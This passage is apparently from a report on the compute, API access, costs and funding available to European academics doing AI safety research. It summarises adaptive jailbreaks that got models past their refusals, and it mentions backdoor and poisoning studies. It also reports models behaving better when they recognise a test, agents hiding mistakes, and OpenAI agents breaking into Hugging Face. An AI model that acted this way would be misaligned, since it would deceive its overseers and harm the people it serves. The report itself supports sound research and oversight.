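Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe required by the best-known definition of open source, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. Anyone who wants to trace a model's behaviour to its training text therefore still needs a fully open model such as Apertus or OLMo.

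The maker also decides which weights to release and when. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own paid service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It kept that promise, though it was not obliged to. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through an API. Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026, although much of the earlier safety research relied on its downloadable Llama models.

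Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows what researchers miss when a company releases only one version of a model. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training to limit misuse. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the released model solved 81 per cent of the problems in the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the restrictions. Researchers who study data filtering would like to compare the two, for example to test how much fine-tuning the released model needs to catch up. Moonshot has not published the unrestricted version, so outsiders cannot check the difference. If the company's figures are right, leaving the data out had a fairly small effect, perhaps because the model could still draw on general programming knowledge.

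Researchers can learn a little about what causes a model's behaviour by comparing successive releases. Moonshot, for example, made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, and the weights of both are public. But Moonshot changed several things at once, including part of the network's design, so researchers cannot tell from the comparison which change caused a difference in behaviour.

Licences are rarely a problem for universities. Moonshot's licence lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, and adds conditions only for companies with large revenues or very many users.

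### Why large open models need public machines

To run at a reasonable speed, a model's weights have to fit in GPU memory. The number of GPUs needed is at least

GPUs = (parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ memory per GPU

rounded up. Each GPU in Alps has 96 GB of fast memory, according to CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs*. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. That requires eleven GPUs, or three Alps nodes.

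Developers usually publish weights at two bytes per parameter, which doubles the memory needed. Full fine-tuning needs much more because the GPUs must store several numbers for every parameter. A common set-up uses 16 bytes per parameter: two for a working copy of the weight, four for a more precise copy, two for the latest correction and eight for running averages of past corrections. The table applies these figures to the 96 GB GPUs in Alps.

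| Parameters | Running at 1 byte | Running at 2 bytes | Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1 GPU | 1 GPU | 2 GPUs |
| 70 billion (the larger Apertus) | 1 GPU | 2 GPUs | 12 GPUs |
| 1 trillion | 11 GPUs | 21 GPUs | 167 GPUs |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 30 GPUs | 59 GPUs | 467 GPUs |

These are minimums, because the GPUs also need memory for the text the model is processing. The smallest model needs at least two GPUs, the same number that O'Brien and colleagues used for each fine-tuning attack.

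Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different parameters. The weights take up about 5.6 TB as published and about 1.4 TB at half a byte per parameter, according to the Chinese technology news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* from IT之家.

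Even the compressed version would fill fifteen GPUs. On four Alps nodes, it would use 384 GPU hours a day, so a small Swiss grant of 32,000 GPU hours could keep it running for 83 days. The full-size version needs fifteen nodes and would use up the grant in about three weeks. Compression saves GPU hours but slightly changes the model, so a safeguard that fails in the compressed version may hold in the original.

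Full fine-tuning of the same model would use up the grant in less than three days. Researchers can avoid using most of that computing time by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA. LoRA needs little more memory for weights than running the model does. But it does not show everything a well-equipped attacker could do, because the attacker could change all the weights.

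A group without access to a large machine has to use much weaker models. In late summer 2026, Mozilla compared the best open models for each kind of hardware. The best overall trailed the leading closed model by three points, the best that fits on one server by ten, and the best for a single GPU by 23. For many academics, the relevant lag is therefore much longer than four months.

### Public services that run open models

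Some computing centres now run open models that academics can query over the internet without reserving GPUs, setting up the software or learning how to divide a model among several nodes.

CSCS opened such a service in July 2026, together with the release of Apertus 1.5. It offers the same kind of interface as OpenAI and Anthropic, so users can reuse existing programs. CSCS's *LLM Inference API Service* lists nine models: four versions of Apertus 1.5, four GLM and Qwen models from Chinese companies, and one Gemma model from Google. CSCS processes everything in Switzerland and does not record prompts or answers, which is useful for researchers whose prompts contain dangerous or personal information.

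Only people with an active project at CSCS can use the service. A project can come from an open call, a partnership or cscs2go, another CSCS access scheme. Project leaders convert some of their node hours into credit. Those in the Swiss AI Initiative can do this online, while others have to ask the CSCS service desk. At the rate of 1 July 2026, a node hour was worth CHF 2.69, or about 67 centimes per GPU hour, so 2,000 node hours bought CHF 5,380 of credit.

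LUMI in Finland runs a similar service called Aitta for anyone with an active project on the machine, wherever they work, so the researcher in Warsaw could use it if she had been granted time on LUMI. LUMI's *Aitta Inference Service* describes automated testing of models as an intended use. LUMI reserves only two nodes for Aitta, so a request for a model that is not already running may have to wait in the machine's ordinary queue. Aitta limits how many requests a user can send per minute but sets no limit over longer periods.

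Several universities offer smaller services. The University of Tartu's *OpenAI-compatible LLM API with access to chat, transcription, and embedding models* includes a DeepSeek model for reasoning and programming. RWTH Aachen University's *LLM Hosting* is still in a trial phase and stores no prompts. FAU, the university in Erlangen and Nuremberg, runs models on its own hardware, according to *Request LLM API key & documentation*.

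Anyone can also try Apertus through Public AI, a non-commercial service, without having a research project. For its first month, September 2025, Public AI set aside more than 115,000 GPU hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries, according to its *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). Amazon's cloud business and CSCS were among the contributors.

These services suit experiments that need thousands of answers, such as comparing how often several models refuse the same requests. LUMI adds no safeguards to the models it provides, so a refusal there comes from the model rather than a company's filter. Researchers should still check the terms of use before sending large numbers of harmful prompts, because LUMI holds users responsible for what they do with the models.

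Users of the services receive only text, so they cannot record activations or change the weights. CSCS does not run models that users have fine-tuned. It refers people who want to run other models on Alps to a tool from the Swiss AI community.

The available models also change quickly. CSCS withdrew the original Apertus assistants on 21 October 2026, three months after their successors appeared. On 16 November it withdrew three more models, including GLM-5.2, which had been released about five months earlier. A team that began a six-month study of GLM-5.2 in July would have lost access before it finished. It could download the weights and continue on its own nodes, but that would take GPU hours, so a careful group would save some of its allocation or choose a model small enough to run elsewhere.

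## When does the research need a commercial API?

European universities can run strong open-weight models on public machines, but they can't download the weights of GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. Researchers who want to know how those models behave have to send text to OpenAI or Anthropic and pay for each token. Open-weight models cannot replace them in research on the most capable systems or on products that people already use.

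### Questions about one particular system

How an agent behaves on a long task depends partly on how capable it is. A weak agent gets stuck early, so researchers never see whether it would have ignored an instruction or hidden a mistake later. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had to be good at hacking, which open-weight models are still worse at.

Researchers also want to know whether a model notices that someone is testing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now tell tests apart from real use more often. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test makes it look safer than it is. A researcher can measure this by giving the model the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as made-up company names, and once without them, then comparing how often it breaks the rules. The result may not carry over to the next model,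 which could notice clues that this one missed.

Safeguards around a deployed product can only be tested on the product itself. Companies add filters and standing instructions that they don't publish, so an academic who recreates the setup around an open model has to guess at them.

More machine time would not remove this dependence, because even a university with enough for a frontier-scale training run would lack the company's training text, post-training methods and filters.

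### EPFL's attacks on safety-trained models

An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, all then at EPFL, used such attacks to test whether leading models would keep refusing harmful requests. The open-weight models they tested included three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. They also tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3.

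The team took 50 harmful requests and adapted its approach to each model. GPT-4 judged whether each answer complied, and the success rate reached 100 per cent on almost every model. The models were vulnerable to different approaches, so using the same prompts on all of them would have made some look much safer than they were.

The figure includes every request for which at least one of many attempts worked, so an ordinary user who asked once would usually have met a refusal. GPT-4 may also have counted vague or wrong answers as successes. The study shows that a persistent attacker could get past the refusals, but not how useful the answers would have been.

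The attacks took a few hours to run. On the closed models, the main expense was API queries, not GPU hours. With up to 100 attempts for each of 50 requests, the attacks needed up to 5,000 queries per model. If each query had 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, 5,000 queries would cost about $90 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The researchers paid less because OpenAI and Anthropic, whom they thank, gave them free access, and they still published results that embarrassed both companies.

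They presented the work in Vienna in summer 2024 and published it at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. EPFL, rather than Google, said in December 2024 that the results were already influencing the development of Google's Gemini 1.5, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss researchers find security flaws in AI models*. The paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues came tenth in Paper Digest's automated ranking of the most influential papers from ICLR 2025. Andriushchenko now leads the safety group at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen.

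Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, have since taken up the argument in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They object that developers typically test their defences against a fixed list of harmful prompts or weak automated attackers. A defence can pass both kinds of test and still fail against someone who studies it first.

### What does a study cost in tokens?

The prices of $4 and $20 are close to what Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, one of its strongest models. Suppose a researcher gives the model 1,000 tasks, each with 20,000 tokens of input (about thirty pages) and 2,000 tokens of output.

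Input: 1,000 × 20,000 = 20 million tokens, at $4 per million = $80

Output: 1,000 × 2,000 = 2 million tokens, at $20 per million = $40

One pass through the tasks therefore costs $120. Five passes on each of three similarly priced models would cost $1,800. Anthropic has offered a 50 per cent discount to customers who submit requests in bulk and wait for the answers, which would cut this to $900.

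Agents cost much more, because the model has no memory between steps. At each step, the researcher's program sends it the whole history of the task again. If a task starts with s tokens of instructions and files, and each of its n steps adds a tokens, the total input is

n × s + a × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The second part grows with the square of the number of steps. In a task that starts with 20,000 tokens, each step might add 500 tokens written by the model and 1,500 returned by its tools. After 100 steps, the model would have read 11.9 million tokens and written only 50,000.

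Caching removes most of this cost, because the company stores the text it has already processed and charges less to read it again. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read stored text, a twentieth of the normal price, and a 25 per cent surcharge to store new text for five minutes. The table assumes that every step finishes before the stored text expires.

| Length of task | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
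|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 11.9 million | $48.60 | $4.43 |
| 200 steps | 43.8 million | $177.20 | $12.77 |

A thousand 100-step tasks would cost about $4,400 with caching and nearly $49,000 without it. The table also leaves out the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which companies bill as output. At 2,000 tokens of reasoning per step, a 100-step task would cost another $4, almost doubling the price with caching.

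The rarer the behaviour, the more tasks a study needs. If an agent behaves well in all of N independent runs, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3 ÷ N. With 1,000 clean runs, that limit is 0.3 per cent. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs, which would cost $3,600 with the short tasks above and about $133,000 with the 100-step ones. A university can therefore afford to test the newest agents for common faults, but mostly not for rare ones.

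A grant of GPU hours cannot pay for a commercial API. CSCS converts node hours into credit only for the open models it runs itself, so a group with a large allocation on Alps may still need separate funding for API research.

### When the model changes or disappears

Nobody can now repeat the Claude half of the EPFL study in the ordinary way. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July 2025, about three months after the ICLR conference, then Claude 3 Opus on 5 January 2026 and Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI shut down a version of GPT-4 Turbo from the same period on 26 March 2026, according to a customer's post under *Deprecation notice* on the company's forum. The Llama and Mistral models can still be downloaded, so another group could check that part of the work.

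Newer models do not last much longer. Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name, and will withdraw Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models, which is enough to finish a set of runs. But a student who compares models over a doctoral project of several years will lose access to some of them.

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again one day. Claude Opus 3 remains open to paying subscribers of the Claude app, but an app is poorly suited to sending thousands of prompts. Researchers can also request API access to certain retired models at the normal price, but Anthropic grants it only in special cases, so a group can't count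 on it for a replication.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and the company replaced that model on 24 November 2026. An experiment that used this name before and after that date would mix two models. Researchers can avoid this by requesting a fixed version and recording which one they used.

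They have lost some control over the experiment as well. Temperature is a setting that determines how much chance enters into the choice of each token. If z is the model's score for a possible next token, that token's probability is

p = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all possible tokens)

where T is the temperature. Near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, so repeated runs give nearly the same answer. A higher temperature makes unusual answers more likely, which helps researchers look for rare failures. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, and earlier versions already rejected unusual settings for the newest models. Researchers now have to repeat each prompt more often to find out how much the answers vary.

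### What customers cannot see or ask

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can show whether it recognised a test or knowingly broke a rule. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning and showed ChatGPT users a summary, giving competition as one of its reasons. Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but moved to summaries with Claude 4 that May, and it withdrew 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026. A summary may leave out the sentence a safety researcher is looking for. Researchers can read the full reasoning of open-weight models, but that doesn't give them the reasoning of a commercial model.

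Companies have also restricted what people can ask about hacking and biology. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI introduced two levels of access to its cybersecurity service, Daybreak, according to its *Changelog*. Both are for approved defenders working on systems whose owners have explicitly authorised the work. An academic who wants to measure how much the strongest models would help an attacker would therefore need OpenAI's approval, and might not qualify as a defender.

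When a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 triggers a filter for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Finout, a company that sells software for tracking cloud costs, reports that Anthropic tells users when this happens and that early data showed it in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. A study made up of questions about viruses could trigger the filter far more often. Researchers could use the notices to measure how well the filter works, but they would learn little about what Fable 5 knows. If they overlooked the notices, they would mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

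The terms of use are a problem even when the model answers. A study of jailbreaks consists largely of requests that the terms forbid, and an automated monitor can flag it as misuse. Anthropic acts against customers whose prompts break its policy too often, and OpenAI also suspends accounts.

### Free credits and their conditions

Both companies give credits to safety researchers, but the amounts are small. Anthropic offers $1,000 to researchers working on safety topics it considers a priority, and more only in rare cases (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). It selects applicants on the first Monday of each month. It can receive thousands of applications in a week and does not reply to applicants it turns down.

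OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes credits of up to $1,000 that expire after 12 months. Applicants must work at an academic or research organisation, or at a non-profit that does research, and OpenAI particularly wants to support those with little money. It reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants wait four to six weeks after the review. The researcher in Warsaw could apply to both companies if they offer their APIs where she works, because neither asks for a partner in a particular country.

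With $1,000 she could run the 1,000 short tasks eight times, or about 225 of the 100-step agent tasks with caching, which is enough for a pilot study. At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU hour, a small Swiss grant of GPU hours would be worth roughly a hundred times as much, but it would not support the same research.

The credits cover only publicly available models. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for very few partners, who test them before launch, and its API does not offer fine-tuning. Researchers who receive credits must still follow the usage rules. Anthropic sends people who study jailbreaks to a separate scheme that pays for reports of flaws, and it considers exemptions for those who already work closely with one of its employees. OpenAI invites researchers to appeal if they think it suspended them by mistake. A researcher without contacts at the company may therefore lose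 an account in the middle of a study and have to appeal to get it back.

OpenAI has a much larger programme for scientists in general. On 29 July 2026, it announced free use of ChatGPT for 100,000 academics, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). It is starting with 10,000 people at selected institutions. The École normale supérieure in Paris is among the first, according to Chakraborty's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Access to Academic Researchers* (2026). OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers* lists grant applications and hypothesis testing among the intended uses. Safety researchers might use ChatGPT to write code or analyse results, but they need the API to test a model systematically.

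When biologists apply for free Claude credits, Anthropic's science programme also assesses each application for biosecurity, to avoid helping research that could cause harm. This is a sensible precaution, but it could exclude a team that wants to find out how dangerous the model's advice is.

### Legal protection for good-faith testing

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a safe harbour, a promise by AI companies not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper argues that access programmes cannot replace independent research because they are underfunded, reach too few people and depend on the companies' interests. None of the seven leading developers it reviewed offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

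Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who test their systems in good faith. In return, researchers would protect users' privacy and avoid harming anyone or disrupting the service. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which published a version of the proposal, notes that the protection would cover research that exposes a company to criticism.

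The promise about accounts probably matters more to academics. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker said that researchers without links to leading laboratories feared losing their accounts, and perhaps their chances of a job at the companies. Such fears are hard to measure because they lead people to drop a study before anyone hears of it.

Companies reasonably object to exempting researchers from safeguards, because they cannot tell from prompts alone whether a user is a researcher or a criminal claiming to be one. Exempting anyone who asked would weaken the safeguards that the research is meant to improve. Universities could help by confirming who their staff are and what they are studying, but this would do little for independent researchers.

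In January 2026, HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside hackers who look for flaws, published a standard agreement that gives researchers authorisation and legal protection when they test an AI system in good faith. It protects them only if the company that owns the system signs up. SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026) describes it as an extension of HackerOne's 2022 agreement for ordinary security research, which many organisations had adopted.

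American law offers no general protection for this research. The US Copyright Office declined to grant it an exemption, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy concludes that it still lacks a clear safe harbour. The main risks come from copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks and from the law against unauthorised access to computers. These laws can also affect European researchers, because most of the companies whose models they test are American. Researchers who pay for an API and send it prompts run much less legal risk than those who try to get around the company's technical protections, but the company can still close their account.

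### Does EU law open another door?

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models such as GPT and Claude, which can perform many kinds of task (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission's AI Office can do this when a company has not supplied enough information to show that it is following the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole.

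The Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses. Before the Commission demands access, the AI Office may discuss the company's own tests and safeguards with it. The demand must state the legal basis, the purpose and the deadline.

This access can go far beyond what any customer gets. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, allows it to include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it, and the Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. The company must not impose limits that seriously hinder the work, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are testing. Evaluators could then read the model's hidden reasoning and test it without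 its filters.

Academics cannot invoke these powers themselves. The Commission decides which model to evaluate and why, but it can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, or by directly appointing members of the scientific panel, a group of independent specialists that advises it under the Act. A researcher at a European university could therefore examine a frontier model's weights, as long as the Commission had already decided to evaluate that model.

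The independence conditions would exclude some of the people best qualified to carry out evaluations. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider shared staff and resources, as well as any contracts with the company under evaluation or another AI company over at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, but someone with posts at both Anthropic and ETH Zurich, as one designer of the 2025 poisoning experiments had, would be hard to appoint. Even a $1,000 grant of API credits might count as a contract, so researchers who hope to serve as experts have reason to keep a record of what they accept.

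Experts must also keep business secrets confidential and have adequate security or access to it. A university department that normally publishes its code and data may find this difficult. An expert could learn more about a model than any outside academic but be unable to publish most of it, whereas the EPFL team published its code and logs.

For most academics, the scientific panel offers a more practical way to influence an evaluation. The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a model it suspects of posing a systemic risk, and the Office can respond by opening an evaluation. A university group that finds a serious weakness through an ordinary API could send the panel its published results. The Commission could then have experts with access to the weights look for the cause.

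## How much public compute goes to safety research, and what holds it back?

Nobody appears to publish how many GPU hours on Europe's public supercomputers go to AI safety research, so the nearest measure is the number of projects and papers. On Alps, safety accounts for roughly a tenth of each. Most of the work comes from a few groups, and the best-documented obstacle is a shortage of engineers rather than GPU hours.

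### Counting safety work on Alps

In June 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative listed 17 large projects that had received computing time. Two have "safe" or "safety" in their titles. One is COMPL-AI++, a framework for testing the safety and legal compliance of language models, led by Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich. The other is the student–teacher pretraining project led by Robert West of EPFL. At least three of the remaining 15 are medical projects, covering radiology, cancer and surgery.

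The count may miss some safety projects, because the list doesn't show which call funded which project and the Initiative does not appear to have published separate lists of winners for its third and fourth calls.

Safety had a slightly larger place in the Initiative's first phase, which ran until September 2024. An older Initiative page lists eleven research areas for that phase. Elliott Ash of ETH Zurich and Caglar Gulcehre of EPFL led work on human-AI alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Tramèr and Carmela Troncoso, then at EPFL, led work on security, red teaming and privacy.

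Papers are a better guide to what researchers did with their time. By May 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Publications & Preprints* listed 107 papers that had benefited from its large or small grants. Seven have titles about attacking AI models, defending them against attacks, or preventing harmful use. Another four are borderline: two on training models to give preferred answers, one on memorisation, and one on websites that opt out of AI training.

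| What the count covers | Total | About safety, by title | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research areas in the first phase | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Large projects, June 2026 | 17 | 2 | 12% |
| Papers, May 2026 | 107 | 7 | 7% |
| Papers, including the borderline ones | 107 | 11 | 10% |

Five of the seven papers come from two sets of authors. Robin Staab, who also worked on the original COMPL-AI, is an author of three. One is about backdoors that carry over to a smaller model trained to imitate the poisoned one, and another is about harmful behaviour that appears only after a user fine-tunes the model. The third is about an attack on pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its weights. Ana-Maria Cretu, Klim Kireev and colleagues wrote two papers on protecting children, one of which tests ways to stop image generators from producing child abuse material.

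These papers fit the first-phase area on security, although the list doesn't assign papers to areas. The list includes less alignment work that is clearly about safety. Gulcehre co-wrote one borderline paper, on a method for training models with reward scores. Developers can use such methods to make a model more capable as easily as to make it safer.

The number of projects or papers is a poor guide to GPU hours, because one project can use many times as much compute as another. The Initiative has access to more than 20 million GPU hours a year, according to the EPFL AI Center's *A language model built for the public good*. If the two safety projects each received 500,000 hours, together they would have about 5 per cent of one year's supply. The actual grants could be larger or smaller.

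### What the two projects have produced

COMPL-AI++ is named after COMPL-AI, a set of tests that researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released in October 2024, before the Initiative's first large call. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) translates the broad requirements of the EU AI Act into properties that researchers can measure. For example, the Act requires systems to be secure, so COMPL-AI tests whether instructions planted by an attacker can take over a model.

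The first version of COMPL-AI used 27 benchmarks, according to INSAIT. The team tested 12 well-known language models with it and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness, according to the OECD's *COMPL-AI*.

The team has since rebuilt the tests on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI* describes plans to cover the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. The team is also replacing tests that have become too easy for the best models. Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, because the new version often grades a model's full written answer, while the old one compared the probabilities of the answer options.

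The current version is still mostly a broad evaluation. Of the 27 tests on its detailed list, nine measure general abilities such as mathematics and programming, two cover resistance to attacks, and one covers toxic language. None tests whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A regulator could use the results to compare products, but not to determine whether a frontier model is dangerous.

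The project's page doesn't mention the grant on Alps, so it is unclear what the grant has added. The team may need the hours to run very large open-weight models.

The student–teacher project has clearer results. Four of its seven academic leads co-wrote *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). The original idea was to rewrite all the training text. The team tested a milder version, keeping the documents unchanged and having a language model add short first-person comments to about 10 per cent of them, based on a written set of values. It then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens.

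Models trained on the comments from the start of pretraining followed the written values better than models trained on them only at the end. They also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. The advantage of starting early on these dilemmas was about 4 percentage points in the smaller models and 19 in the larger ones. Adding the comments only at the end worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks. The larger models were also trained on five times as much text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of model size from that of more text.

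Each of the larger models would take about 8,600 GPU hours on Alps by the standard estimate. The study's main models, five versions at each size, would take at most about 48,000 hours, or roughly a tenth of a 500,000-hour grant. This total excludes failed runs, side experiments and the time needed to write 51 million comments.

### Safety work that the titles miss

Counting projects by title misses safety work inside general projects. The Initiative lists Apertus as "Swiss LLM – the open LLM from the Alps", which doesn't mention its planted poisons or its work on memorisation. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) is another example. It describes a searchable index of Apertus's training text, built on Alps, and calls it a critical safety tool. The index covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens, so a phrase missing from the index may still appear in the rest of the text.

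The list of papers is also six months old. *All-in-One* (2026), a study of attacks that exploit the ways people transform language models, appeared in October and credits the Initiative for time on Alps. Safety tests on finished models may not appear under any grant. An EPFL laboratory worked with the UN's computing centre to evaluate how Apertus behaves inside an institution, according to the EPFL AI Center's *EPFL Lab and UNICC advance responsible AI through joint evaluation*.

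The biggest uncertainty is how much of Apertus's next training run to count as safety research. EPFL (2026) advertised for engineers to build safety into pretraining and apply the methods to a planned Apertus model with 700 billion parameters. The advertised budget for pretraining was more than 10 million GPU hours a year. Counting all of those hours as safety research would be misleading, because the team would train the next Apertus anyway, and it would put safety's share at up to half of the Initiative's yearly hours. But if the safety text goes into the main run, the GPU hours spent on it are hard to separate from the rest.

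### EuroHPC and the national machines

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for EuroHPC, which would require going through the awards of every call. One large award is on record, and it went to industry. In 2024, four start-ups won eight million GPU hours on two EuroHPC machines in an EU competition, according to the technology blog AndroGuider (*Unbabel Among First AI Startups to Win Millions of GPU Training Hours*, 2024). The winners included companies working on financial documents, social media and translation. The award was nearly as large as the total the Initiative awarded in its third call.

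Acknowledgements in papers show which machines safety researchers use, but a few papers can't replace a count. *LLM Forensics* (2026), on locating backdoors inside a model, used France's national supercomputer Jean Zay. *PoTS* (2025), on detecting backdoors, used FactoryIA, another French public machine. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), on comparing the safety of models without an answer key, used Norwegian public machines. None of the three credits a EuroHPC award.

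National centres may therefore support more safety research than a search of the Swiss or EU programmes would find. They also suit these projects, which examine existing models and rarely need more than a national allocation. A researcher in a country with a good national machine has little reason to compete for time on a European one unless she wants to pretrain a model.

### How Britain funds safety research

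The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund reserved for alignment research, in July 2025. The fund has raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If all the money went to those projects, each would get £450,000 on average.

At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU hour, £27 million would buy about 12 million hours, roughly what the Swiss AI Initiative plans to give out in a year. But the British grants also pay for people, and many of the projects need little computing time. Researchers at Yale and MIT, for example, are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI. A team at Stanford does need GPUs, to test a more predictable training method at a larger scale.

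European academics can apply to the fund. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, that the first winners work in eight countries, and that a second round was due in summer 2026. Granted AI says the offer includes dedicated computing resources. Applicants should check the current rules on eligible countries. The researcher in Warsaw might find this fund more useful than a grant on Alps, because it could pay her salary.

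Some of the money comes from companies whose models the researchers may study. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also take part. The institute's expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals, which gives some protection against company influence. But a group that depends on the fund may still hesitate to embarrass a donor.

Safety researchers have used Britain's public machines Baskerville and Isambard, but there appears to be no public figure for the share of Isambard-AI's time that goes to safety, or for the institute's total computing power. Isambard-AI is a national machine, so a researcher elsewhere in Europe would probably need a British partner to use it, just as she needs a Swiss partner to use Alps.

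### What holds safety research back?

#### Engineers are harder to get than hours

The strongest evidence that a shortage of engineers holds back safety research comes from an EPFL job advertisement. The safety pretraining group already had access to more than 10 million GPU hours a year. To use them, it needed $1 million from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, to hire engineers for two years at pay "well above standard academic scales". At $3 per GPU hour, the computing time would be worth about $30 million a year, sixty times the award's yearly value.

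The advertisement is for people who can keep large training runs stable, run reinforcement learning, produce synthetic text or test models. According to the advertisement, no single person is likely to have all four skills. A small safety group is unlikely to have even one person with any of them.

The Initiative lends engineers to projects, but it has few of them. Even if the 17 large projects shared all the engineers' time from the first two calls equally, each would get less than six months of one person's work. Twelve people from CSCS and four from the suppliers Nvidia and HPE co-wrote the technical report on training Apertus (Coles and colleagues), which gives an idea of how much help a very large run takes. On Alps, AI researchers bring their own software instead of using a standard set maintained by the centre. Experienced teams like this freedom, but newcomers have more to set up.

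Safety groups elsewhere buy in the same skills. *TamperBench* (2026), which presents tests of whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, thanks the company Equistamp for programming several of the defences and evaluations.

#### Few groups apply, or few can

The Initiative does not publish how many applications it receives on each topic, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety projects are rare because few groups apply or because reviewers reject them. The British fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which suggests that there is no general lack of interest. It funded about one in thirteen. However, many of the applicants wanted money for mathematics or theory and might have no use for a supercomputer.

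Few people have been able to lead a large safety project on Alps. Until the fourth call, the leader had to come from the ETH Domain, where the papers suggest only a few groups work on safety. The winners of the fourth call will show whether this rule was holding safety research back.

Safety researchers can also get compute elsewhere. The *TamperBench* team ran its experiments on a cluster owned by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, although some team members had support from Tübingen in Germany. The best-known pretraining studies used commercial contracts or company machines. A group that can get GPUs from a safety organisation has little reason to write a proposal for time on a general-purpose supercomputer and wait for it to be reviewed.

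#### Safety has no reserved share

Safety accounts for 12 per cent of the Initiative's large projects, compared with about 11 per cent if projects were divided equally among the nine topics in its calls. The lack of a reserved share has therefore not obviously hurt safety research, though the comparison is rough because one project can belong to several topics.

A reserved share might still attract groups that would not otherwise apply. The British fund drew hundreds of applications to a single theme, but it also offered salaries, so its results don't show how many groups would apply for reserved GPU hours alone.

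#### Reviewers may prefer useful products

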